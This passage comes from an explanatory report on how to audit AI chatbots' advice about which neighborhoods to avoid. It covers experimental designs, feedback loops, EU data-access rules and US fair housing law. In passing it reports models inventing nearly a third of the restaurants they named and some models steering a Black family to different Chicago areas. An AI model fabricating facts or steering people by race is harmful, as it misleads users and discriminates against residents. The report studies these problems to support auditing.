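Outsiders have run a similar test on Google's search results without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) wrote a browser extension that more than 80 volunteers used for five months. In about 57,000 searches, the extension randomly either left the results alone or rearranged them. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also put ads or shopping boxes on the page, the top result lost 66% of its clicks. A similar tool could add or remove a neighborhood in a chatbot's list of places to eat and record what the user clicks next.

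A result like this applies only to people who use the service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show how to extend it to everyone, using an invented shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google and 70% of those while it ranks in the top two. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, they multiply 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 and conclude that Google can influence about 30% of the site's search traffic. The same calculation for a street would give a much lower figure, because most people walking there never asked for advice about whether to go.

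Volunteers may not be typical either. For *Market or Markets?* (2024), a study of Google's market share, the polling company YouGov approached 2,000 Americans, and 926 completed a survey and installed a tracking extension. Those who installed it were slightly more likely to have high trust in Google Search and to use it every day. A panel like that would probably overstate how many people follow a chatbot's advice. It would also record clicks, but someone who clicks on a restaurant in an area the chatbot advised against may still eat somewhere else.

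### Step three: measure the effect on the place

Comparing users no longer works at this step. Suppose 1,000 people who walk down a street each week all use the same app, and the company warns a random half of them. If 30% of the warned half stay away, the street loses 150 people. The experiment correctly shows that the warning keeps away 30% of those who get it. But everyone who still comes, warned or not, walks down the same emptier street, so the two groups face the same risk of robbery. The company would see no difference in risk and might conclude that its warnings don't affect safety. The comparison would also miss the café's loss of 15% of its passing trade, because the café isn't in either group.

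Statisticians call this interference between users. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that it hardly matters for clicks on search results, because people don't see one another's clicks. But on a street, other people's choices are a large part of what the auditor wants to measure.

The company therefore has to randomize places. It could take several hundred neighborhoods that its system now warns about, drop the warning for a random half, and compare visits, opening hours and shop closures in the two groups a year later. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the medical equivalent, a cluster-randomized trial, in which only some caregivers get the model and researchers compare outcomes between the two groups of patients. They prefer this to comparing the same patients before and after, because other policies and general trends may change at the same time.

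The number of neighborhoods depends on how much visits vary for unrelated reasons, such as roadworks or a new cinema. The standard formula is

areas per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation ÷ effect)²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If changes in visits typically vary by 15% between areas and the warning changes visits by 5%, the ratio is 3, so each group needs 15.7 × 9, or about 141 areas. The table gives the numbers for other effects. The last column assumes that the auditor can explain half of the variation with data on each area's earlier visits.

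| Change in visits | What might cause it | Areas per group, 15% variation | Areas per group, 7.5% variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AI guides a tenth of visits and everyone obeys | 35 | 9 |
| 5% | AI guides a sixth of visits and 30% obey | 141 | 35 |
| 3% | AI guides a tenth of visits and 30% obey | 392 | 98 |
| 1.5% | A response about as strong as the fall in occupancy after an Airbnb warning | 1,568 | 392 |

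Nguyen and Lin studied 186 neighborhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles. Even if every one had a warning, that would be too few for the 5% row at 15% variation. With ten warned neighborhoods in each city, an auditor would need 29 cities.

Detecting a change in danger is much harder. The Chicago visitor data imply that a 5% drop in visits raises the risk of robbery or street theft by about 1.3%. If changes in that risk vary by 30% between areas, detecting that increase would take more than 8,000 areas per group, according to the formula. An audit can realistically measure lost visits and closed shops, and estimate the added danger from studies like the Chicago one.

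A company that doesn't want to leave any area out permanently can stagger the rollout. It might add or remove a warning in 47 areas a month for six months, in random order, and compare the areas that have changed with those still waiting. Once the last group has changed, there is no comparison group left, so the company can't use the experiment to measure slower effects, such as a café closing a year later.

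#### Spillover into nearby areas

People who avoid one neighborhood usually go somewhere else, as they did after the mass shootings that Cuellar and Jung studied. If they go to an unwarned area in the comparison group, the gap between warned and unwarned areas overstates the loss. Comparisons of house prices on either side of a border can have the same problem.

One remedy for spillover is to give each cluster of neighboring areas the same advice. This requires more areas, because neighbors tend to change together. If the company groups neighborhoods in fours and their changes correlate at 0.3, it needs about 268 neighborhoods per group, or 67 clusters, instead of 141. Another remedy is to vary the share of areas with warnings from city to city. If unwarned areas gain more visitors in cities where most other areas have warnings, the extra gain measures the spillover.

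#### Whether it is right to withhold warnings

Some people in such a trial would walk down a street the system would otherwise have told them to avoid, and a few might be robbed there. Suppose each of 141 unwarned streets gets 6,000 extra visits a year, and the risk of robbery is 20 in a million per visit, compared with 10 in a million on the road the visitor would have taken instead. The trial would then lead to eight or nine more robberies of these visitors a year. The extra walkers would make the street a little safer for everybody else, but this wouldn't help the visitors who were robbed.

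Keeping the warnings also harms people who never agreed to them, such as the café owner. Each new model version may change which neighborhoods it warns about without anyone measuring the result. A trial is easiest to defend where the evidence for a warning is so weak that nobody knows whether keeping or dropping it does more good. The trial should leave out places with a specific current danger, such as a series of attacks that police are investigating, and have a rule for stopping early if visitors come to harm.

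Publishing the results can also hurt the neighborhoods. Nguyen and Lin reported how far the models' ratings differed from recorded crime instead of ranking the places rated most dangerous. They presented the low ratings as evidence of bias, not as travel advice.

### Step four: check whether news from the place still reaches the rating

A rating can be corrected only if somebody still sees what happens in the place. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs. A hospital might use a model to refuse ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, which could include people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the machines later improve enough to save some of these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them gets the treatment.

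To audit neighborhood ratings, the auditor counts the new reviews, articles and crime reports that reach the system each month and compares areas with and without warnings. If the count drops sharply in the warned areas, their next rating will be based on old material. The auditor can also look for places that have clearly changed, such as neighborhoods where homicides have halved over five years, and check whether newer versions of the model rate them as safer. If the ratings haven't changed, either the new evidence isn't reaching the model or the model gives it too little weight.

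*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests two partial remedies. A developer can give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and can look for cases where doctors decided without the AI or treated a patient despite a poor forecast. For a street, the equivalent evidence comes from regulars, delivery drivers and travelers who never asked the AI, and inverse-probability weighting can make up for how few they are. However, regulars know which corner to avoid, so their experience may make the street look safer than a stranger would find it.

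A company can also test the whole loop at once with a method from *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014). The company adds a small random amount to each rating before publishing it, then checks how much of that amount shows up in the next rating. Suppose the system rates a street 5.0 and the company publishes 5.2. If the next rating is on average 0.06 higher than it would have been, 30% of the addition has fed back into the rating, so the loop gain is 0.3. Because the company chose the amount at random, nothing else on the street could explain the pattern. The company can use this method without knowing how the feedback happens, whether through empty streets or copied text.

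Wager and colleagues tested the method on about 100,000 records from a search engine. They used half to build the model and added artificial feedback to the other half. The method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, but they did not test it on a naturally occurring feedback loop.

This test can rule out a strong loop much more easily than it can measure a weak one. Suppose ratings vary by half a point for unrelated reasons and the random additions are typically a quarter of a point. Detecting a gain of 0.17, the least cautious estimate for a world in which AI guides a tenth of visits, would take about 1,100 neighborhoods. Detecting the most cautious estimate, 0.004, would take about two million. The additions must also be the same for every user and independent between neighboring places, or spillover will blur the result. The method suits apps with numerical scores. A chatbot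 company could instead randomize whether a borderline neighborhood appears in the answer.

### What outsiders can do without the company

No published audit appears to have covered all four steps for advice about places. Nguyen and Lin carried out the first step for seven models. Culotta and colleagues measured the effect of Airbnb warnings on individual listings, but those warnings came from guests, and the study didn't track changes in the neighborhoods' shops or safety.

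Researchers with no access to a company's records can start by asking a chatbot the same questions every month. Nguyen and Lin queried the commercial models only once, so their study can't show whether the ratings change over time. They also found that the same question can get different ratings for technical reasons. The service they used to reach DeepSeek V4 passed requests to many hosting companies, some of which ran different versions of the model, so they had to stick to one host. An auditor should therefore record the date, the model version, the host and whether web search was on, and repeat each question several times.

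Dated model versions offer a kind of accidental experiment. If a new version lowers a neighborhood's rating by a point although crime there hasn't changed, the auditor can compare its visitor numbers with those of neighborhoods whose ratings stayed the same. Companies retire old versions, so auditors have to save the answers while the model is still available. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama or Qwen, but fewer people may take travel advice from those. The version a researcher queries may also behave differently from the consumer app, which can remember earlier conversations.

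Borders between neighborhoods are also useful. Most of the models that Nguyen and Lin tested rated a place by its name, so two sides of a street can have different ratings despite nearly identical conditions. An auditor could compare visits on the two sides before and after chatbots became common, much as Koster and van Ommeren did with Dutch house prices. The earlier figures matter because the two names probably already had different reputations.

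Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that researchers can sometimes identify a prediction's effect without an experiment if the prediction takes only a few separate values. For example, if an app hides every area below a certain score, an auditor can compare places just above and just below that cut-off, as Foged and colleagues did with the Danish list.

All of these comparisons need visitor counts, which usually come from phone location data. The counts are noisy for a single street. The average venue in Fe and Sanfelice's Chicago study had 315 recorded visits a month, and chance alone would typically move that count by about 6%, more than the 5% effect an auditor may be looking for. Averages over many venues are more reliable, but people whose phones aren't in the data may behave differently.

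### What European law lets researchers see

Since October 29, 2025, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, has let qualified researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). On August 31, 2026, the Commission extended these rules to ChatGPT by designating it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November as OpenAI's deadline to comply, but the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027. So as of early December 2026, researchers can't yet rely on these rules to get ChatGPT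 data.

The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unsettled whether the designation also covers ordinary chat. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. For place advice, the distinction could determine what researchers get. If a tourist asks which parts of Malmö to avoid and ChatGPT searches the web, the answer comes from the search function, but if it answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover the answer.

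The law lets researchers vetted by a regulator request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights and public security. An auditor might ask how often people in each city asked about safety, which neighborhoods the answers warned about, and when those warnings changed. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles such requests, requires the data to be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Monthly totals for each neighborhood should therefore be easier to justify than copies of private conversations. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which may not be much because the service gives most of its answers in private.

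Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. An audit of place advice would similarly study whether the advice takes visitors away from shops and restaurants. The auditors would have to persuade a regulator that lost visitors are a systemic risk. The clearest argument is probably discrimination, if the warnings fall mainly on minority neighborhoods.

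Access to data would help most with the second and fourth steps. Researchers would still need OpenAI's cooperation to have a warning dropped in 141 neighborhoods, or would have to use whatever changes come with each new model. The rules also concern risks within the EU, so they could support an audit of Malmö or Marseille but probably not Chicago.

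## Whether to warn, reword or withhold

An audit can take a year or more, and in the meantime a chatbot has to respond to travelers who ask which areas to avoid. Its developer can let it warn them, have it decline to answer, or change what its warnings contain. American property websites faced much the same choice in 2021, and US officials reopened the debate in 2026.

### The case for warning people

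Some streets are more dangerous than others, and the models' ratings partly reflect this, since GPT-4o's closely followed violent crime in Chicago. Refusing to answer would mainly hurt newcomers, because residents and travelers with local friends already know which streets are dangerous. A newcomer who gets no answer still has to choose a hotel, and will probably go by rumor, an old forum thread or the look of the people on the street.

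The harm a warning does to the street is also less certain than the harm to a visitor who isn't warned. If AI guides a tenth of visits, the more cautious estimates suggest that its warnings barely change how dangerous a street is. But a visitor may be badly hurt if the chatbot doesn't mention a series of attacks there.

Facts can also correct a prejudice. Inman's *The biggest questions and answers about portals ditching crime data* (2021) quotes Randy Carroll, a sales manager at a property technology company. He said that violent crime had recently jumped in a historically white neighborhood of Atlanta, while his own mostly Black neighborhood had stayed safer. A buyer without crime figures would probably have guessed the opposite.

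Craig Trainor, who enforces fair housing law at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), has made the fullest official version of this case. In a letter of April 24, 2026, Trainor (2026) argued that people of every race want to avoid violent crime, and that buyers pay agents for this kind of knowledge and shouldn't have to research it themselves.

### The case for saying nothing

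Most of the harm from a warning falls on residents and shopkeepers, and the warning may reflect stigma as well as real danger, as the models' penalty on Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles suggests. Some of the damage can last, for instance if a café closes.

Visitors may gain very little from a warning. Suppose 6,000 people a year ask a chatbot before walking down a street, and 30% of them obey its warning and take the next road instead. The risk of robbery per walk is 20 in a million on the street and 10 in a million on the next road. The 1,800 people who switch avoid 0.018 robberies a year, or about one every 56 years. If a traveler would pay $5,000 to avoid a robbery, the warning is worth $90 a year to the whole group. If one in ten of them would have spent $6 on the street, its shops lose $1,080 a year.

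Most of that money probably goes to shops on another road, so the city as a whole loses much less. But on these invented figures, the visitors' gain exceeds the street's loss only when the extra risk is above about 120 in a million. The extra risk during a current series of attacks could easily be that high, but the risk behind a general remark that an area is "rough at night" probably wouldn't be.

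### The property sites that dropped crime data

Realtor.com removed the crime map from its search results in early December 2021, saying it wanted to avoid penalizing Black and Latino communities, according to The Real Deal's *Realtor.com nixes crime map in effort to promote fair housing* (2021). On December 13, Redfin announced that it would not add crime data, which it had never shown, and urged every property site to leave it out. A week later, Trulia said it would drop its heat map of high and low crime in early 2022, according to Inman's *Zillow-owned Trulia will ditch crime data beginning in 2022* (2021). Zillow, which owns Trulia, already showed no crime data on its main site.

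Redfin's *Neighborhood Crime Data Doesn’t Belong on Real Estate Sites* (2021), by its chief growth officer, Christian Taubman, gives the most detailed reasons for withholding crime data. People told Redfin they wanted to know about safety, but some meant violent crime, some trash on the street and some how often they would see homeless people. Most crimes go unreported, so police figures for a single neighborhood could easily mislead. Taubman also looked at the national survey of crime victims but worried that respondents' racial bias would carry over into the data.

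The argument about unreported crime is sound, and the Bogotá study of victims' reports supports it. The argument about the survey is weaker. Taubman's evidence was that victims described offenders as young, male and Black more often than those groups' share of the population would predict. That doesn't prove bias, because offenders need not mirror the population. He also argued that because most reported crimes go unsolved, some may not have been crimes, but most burglaries that go unsolved did take place.

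Taubman didn't want the data to disappear. He told Inman that buyers would still find it elsewhere, and that the extra effort might make them "think about it a little bit more". Redfin kept its school ratings because it considered that data more accurate, although they can also turn buyers away from a neighborhood. When Inman asked what discrimination the decision would prevent, Taubman named nothing measurable. He said the company wasn't trying to shape the housing market, yet he had acknowledged in his own post that new data can change whether people live and invest in a neighborhood.

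Nicole Mickle, an agent in Orlando, objected that buyers would conclude the sites were hiding crime. Something similar happened in the Airbnb simulation, where guests who realized that the site hid warnings became a little suspicious of every listing. Buyers on a property site would probably be most suspicious of places that already have a bad name, so a blank map could leave a stigma in place. Other agents agreed with Redfin. Teresa Boardman, who owns a brokerage in Minnesota, said the industry shouldn't be the one deciding which neighborhoods are high-crime.

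Critics also blamed the government. *HUD Says Realtors Can Now Speak the Truth* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the Biden administration's renewed support for claims of unintended discrimination made sites afraid to publish anything that could look like steering. The timing fits this explanation, and Realtor.com told buyers that the law barred agents from answering questions about safety. But Redfin had left out crime data before the administration took office, citing the quality of the data.

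Buyers can still get crime information elsewhere. NeighborhoodScout calculates separate indexes for four kinds of violent crime and three kinds of property crime, according to Banker & Tradesman. A browser extension listed in the Chrome Web Store adds a crime heat map to Redfin's search map, which has never had its own. Chatbots are now another source, and Grok cited two crime-rating sites when it answered a question about Billings. Withholding by one kind of company therefore does little to limit the supply of ratings, though fewer people may come across one without looking for it.

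It is also unclear whether the removals helped any neighborhood. The closest evidence is the American study of estate agents' wording, in which prices in minority neighborhoods rose after neighborhood labels disappeared from property descriptions. A crime map is a different kind of label, but researchers could test its removal in much the same way, by comparing areas Trulia had colored as dangerous with similar areas it hadn't, before and after 2022.

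### What fair housing law forbids

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 doesn't contain the word "steering", which the Supreme Court defined in 1979 as directing buyers who want equivalent homes to different areas because of their race. Trainor lists examples from HUD's rules. An agent may not use the race of an area's residents as a reason to discourage somebody from buying a home there, exaggerate the area's drawbacks or fail to mention its good features. The last example is an omission, so an adviser can break the rule without giving a warning.

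Trainor argues in his letter that agents may discuss crime and schools as long as they treat clients alike and don't intend to discriminate. He relies on a 1990 opinion by Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that a broker who steers customers of every race to the same neighborhood is not guilty of racial steering. Trainor concludes that an agent who points everybody toward low-crime areas is within the law.

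The letter was aimed partly at the National Association of Realtors, the agents' trade body, which had published an article headlined "Is This a Safe Neighborhood? Don't Answer That". Meenan (2026), in *HUD Delivers Rebuke to NAR on School and Crime Data Sharing*, describes the letter as a criticism of the industry's advice. In its reply, *FAQs on Steering, Crime and Schools*, the association accepts that buyers should have accurate data. It tells agents to give all clients the same kind of information and to leave out opinions and hearsay, because courts have sometimes treated racially coded remarks about crime as evidence of intent to discriminate.

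A chatbot could follow the first half of that advice by giving everyone the same warnings, but fail the second because those warnings often rest on other people's opinions and hearsay.

Two findings about language models also differ in whether people are treated equally. In the audit by Samad and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 sent a Black family to different parts of Chicago than other families who made the same request. That is the classic form of steering when a human agent does it, and investigators detect it by sending matched pairs of buyers to the same agent. The penalty on Hispanic neighborhoods in Los Angeles lowers the rating equally for everyone who asks. Under Trainor's reading, that is probably not steering unless someone could show that the rating was low "because of" race. It is unclear how a court would apply a test of intent to a model that learned the penalty from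 its training text.

Another legal theory, disparate impact, covers practices that treat everyone alike but harm one group more without good reason. Suppose a rental site hides every neighborhood that a model rates below 5, and this removes ten of a city's 20 mostly Hispanic neighborhoods but only three of its 20 others. Under HUD's current test, the plaintiffs would first have to prove that the rule causes this gap. The site would then have to show that it needs the rule for a legitimate purpose, such as renters' safety. Even then, it would lose if the plaintiffs showed that a less harmful rule would serve the same purpose, perhaps one based on street robberies per visit.

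In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete that test and leave the matter to the courts. The rules have changed with each administration. HUD adopted the test in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a revised version that a court blocked before it took effect, and restored the original in 2023. The department now argues that the rules add little because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. People could still bring disparate impact claims without the rules, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, but Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* predicts that these claims will become harder to win in practice.

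In August, HUD (2026) proposed a similar change for organizations it funds, with comments due by October 9. Navigate, a housing organization, notes that the existing rules stay in force unless HUD publishes a final rule, which HUD appears not to have done by early December 2026. *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act’s Steering Prohibition*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes Trainor's letter as part of a wider federal move toward punishing only intentional discrimination.

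States can take a different course, since HUD says its proposal doesn't override their laws. The California Civil Rights Department opposed the proposal in its *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026). In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026). A company that offers the same housing chatbot nationwide may therefore have to satisfy the strictest state.

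### Why travel advice may fall outside this law

The Fair Housing Act concerns homes, and HUD's definition of steering applies to people "seeking, negotiating for, buying or renting a dwelling", not to a tourist deciding where to eat. The law applies mainly to housing providers, such as landlords and estate agents, and to banks. Inman concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was not a direct provider, and that a chatbot answering general questions about who lives where was not an obvious violation. Samad and colleagues, who work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, add that people misdirected by a chatbot have no protection similar to the legal and ethical duties that bind agents.

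The distinction is less clear when a chatbot shows listings. In the same 2023 article, Sean Frank, who runs a property company in Florida, used the Redfin plugin for ChatGPT to ask for mostly Jewish and mostly Black neighborhoods around Orlando, and then for homes in them. The chatbot returned Redfin links. Redfin said that its plugin used only criteria such as price and location, and that ChatGPT had supplied the rest. It also said that an assistant should refuse questions based on protected traits in any conversation about housing, as a well-trained agent would. Zillow has since built its own app into ChatGPT.

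Such a refusal rule would have stopped Frank, but not a renter who asks which areas to avoid, because that question mentions no protected trait. The few recorded tests suggest that chatbots answer it. ChatGPT told Elizabeth Delmelle that most of Kensington was a poor choice for small children, and GPT-4o-mini rarely refused to say which of two countries was safer. The same warning can be travel advice to a tourist and discouragement to a renter, and a developer can't always tell who is asking.

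The law might come to apply to AI advice about neighborhoods much as it did to Facebook's housing ads. Advertisers had used Facebook's tools to keep housing ads from certain groups, and in 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a Justice Department case over its advertising algorithms, the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Lee Davenport, a property coach, told Inman that regulators could similarly pursue an AI platform once people with legal duties start working through it.

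### Narrower warnings

Developers can also change the warning itself. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of crime and recommendation, not from trials of reworded advice.

Naming a street, an hour and a type of crime limits the damage a warning does. Suppose a neighborhood gets 10,000 evening visits a week, 500 of them to one troubled street, and 30% of people obey a warning. The neighborhood loses 3,000 visits if the warning covers all of it, but at most 150 if the warning covers only the street. Naming the crime also helps travelers decide what to do, since someone worried about pickpockets can still go to the market and keep their wallet out of their back pocket. It would also separate the different meanings of "safety" that troubled Redfin.

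The drawback is that small areas have few crimes. If 40 robberies a year fell at random on 80 equally safe streets, about seven streets would have two or more. A system that warned about those seven would be responding to chance, and next year it would warn about others. Ten robberies on one street in five years would be much better evidence that the street is more dangerous, because chance would almost never produce that many.

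Giving the risk per visit along with a comparison would make overreaction less likely. In the example above, a chatbot could truthfully say that the street is twice as dangerous as the next road, or that about 20 walks in a million there end in a robbery, compared with 10 on the next road. For the traveler who would pay $5,000 to avoid a robbery, avoiding the extra risk is worth five cents per walk, far less than the inconvenience of a detour. But calculating the risk per visit requires visitor counts, which few systems have. Models made up nearly a third of the restaurants they named, and a model without visitor counts might make up a robbery rate too, so the rate should come from a database.

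### Warnings that expire

A traveler who stays away never learns that a danger has passed, so a warning needs some other way to end. One option is to give it an expiry date and renew it only if there have been new incidents since it was last issued. Otherwise, an AI could keep renewing it forever because of an article from 2012. How long a warning lasts should depend on the danger, perhaps a few weeks for a series of attacks and a year for pickpockets at a station.

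With a short limit, a warning could lapse even though the risk hadn't changed, because a street that averages two robberies a year has about a 14% chance of a year with none. Longer limits can be slow to reflect improvement. In Denmark, four-year averages kept areas on the ghetto list after they had improved.

### Corrections and new evidence

Residents could also correct what a system has learned, since their judgments of Detroit's streets differed from those of both outsiders and models. But landlords and shopkeepers have a reason to deny real trouble, so it would be safer to accept only corrections of checkable facts, such as the closure of a bar that used to attract fights. Letting residents see the ratings also carries a risk, because publishing every rating would create something like Sweden's police list, after which prices fell in the listed areas. Letting people look up their own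 street without publishing a ranking would avoid some of that risk.

Recommending places with few recent reviews would bring in evidence that nobody currently collects. In the simulated restaurant loop, moving less popular venues up the list cut the number of unvisited venues in Boston by more than half. Gains in practice could be slow. Suppose 2,000 people a month ask for ten places to eat, and one of the ten always comes from a pool of 400 little-reviewed restaurants. If one in 20 of those suggestions leads to a visit and one visitor in ten writes a review, the pool gains ten reviews a month. It would take more than three years to average one new review per restaurant.

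Sending people somewhere to learn about the place is easier to justify for dinner than for safety, because a bad meal does little harm. A developer shouldn't send people down a street that may be dangerous just to find out whether it is. But where the evidence of danger is weak, the developer could stop steering people away and tell them why.

That last step, admitting that the evidence is thin, is the simplest change, but it could easily backfire. A cautious traveler may take "there is little recent information about this area" as a polite warning, the same way Mickle expected buyers to take a missing crime map. The risk is greatest if a chatbot uses the phrase mostly for poor or minority neighborhoods. The chatbot would have to say the same about a wealthy suburb with equally little evidence, which an auditor could check.
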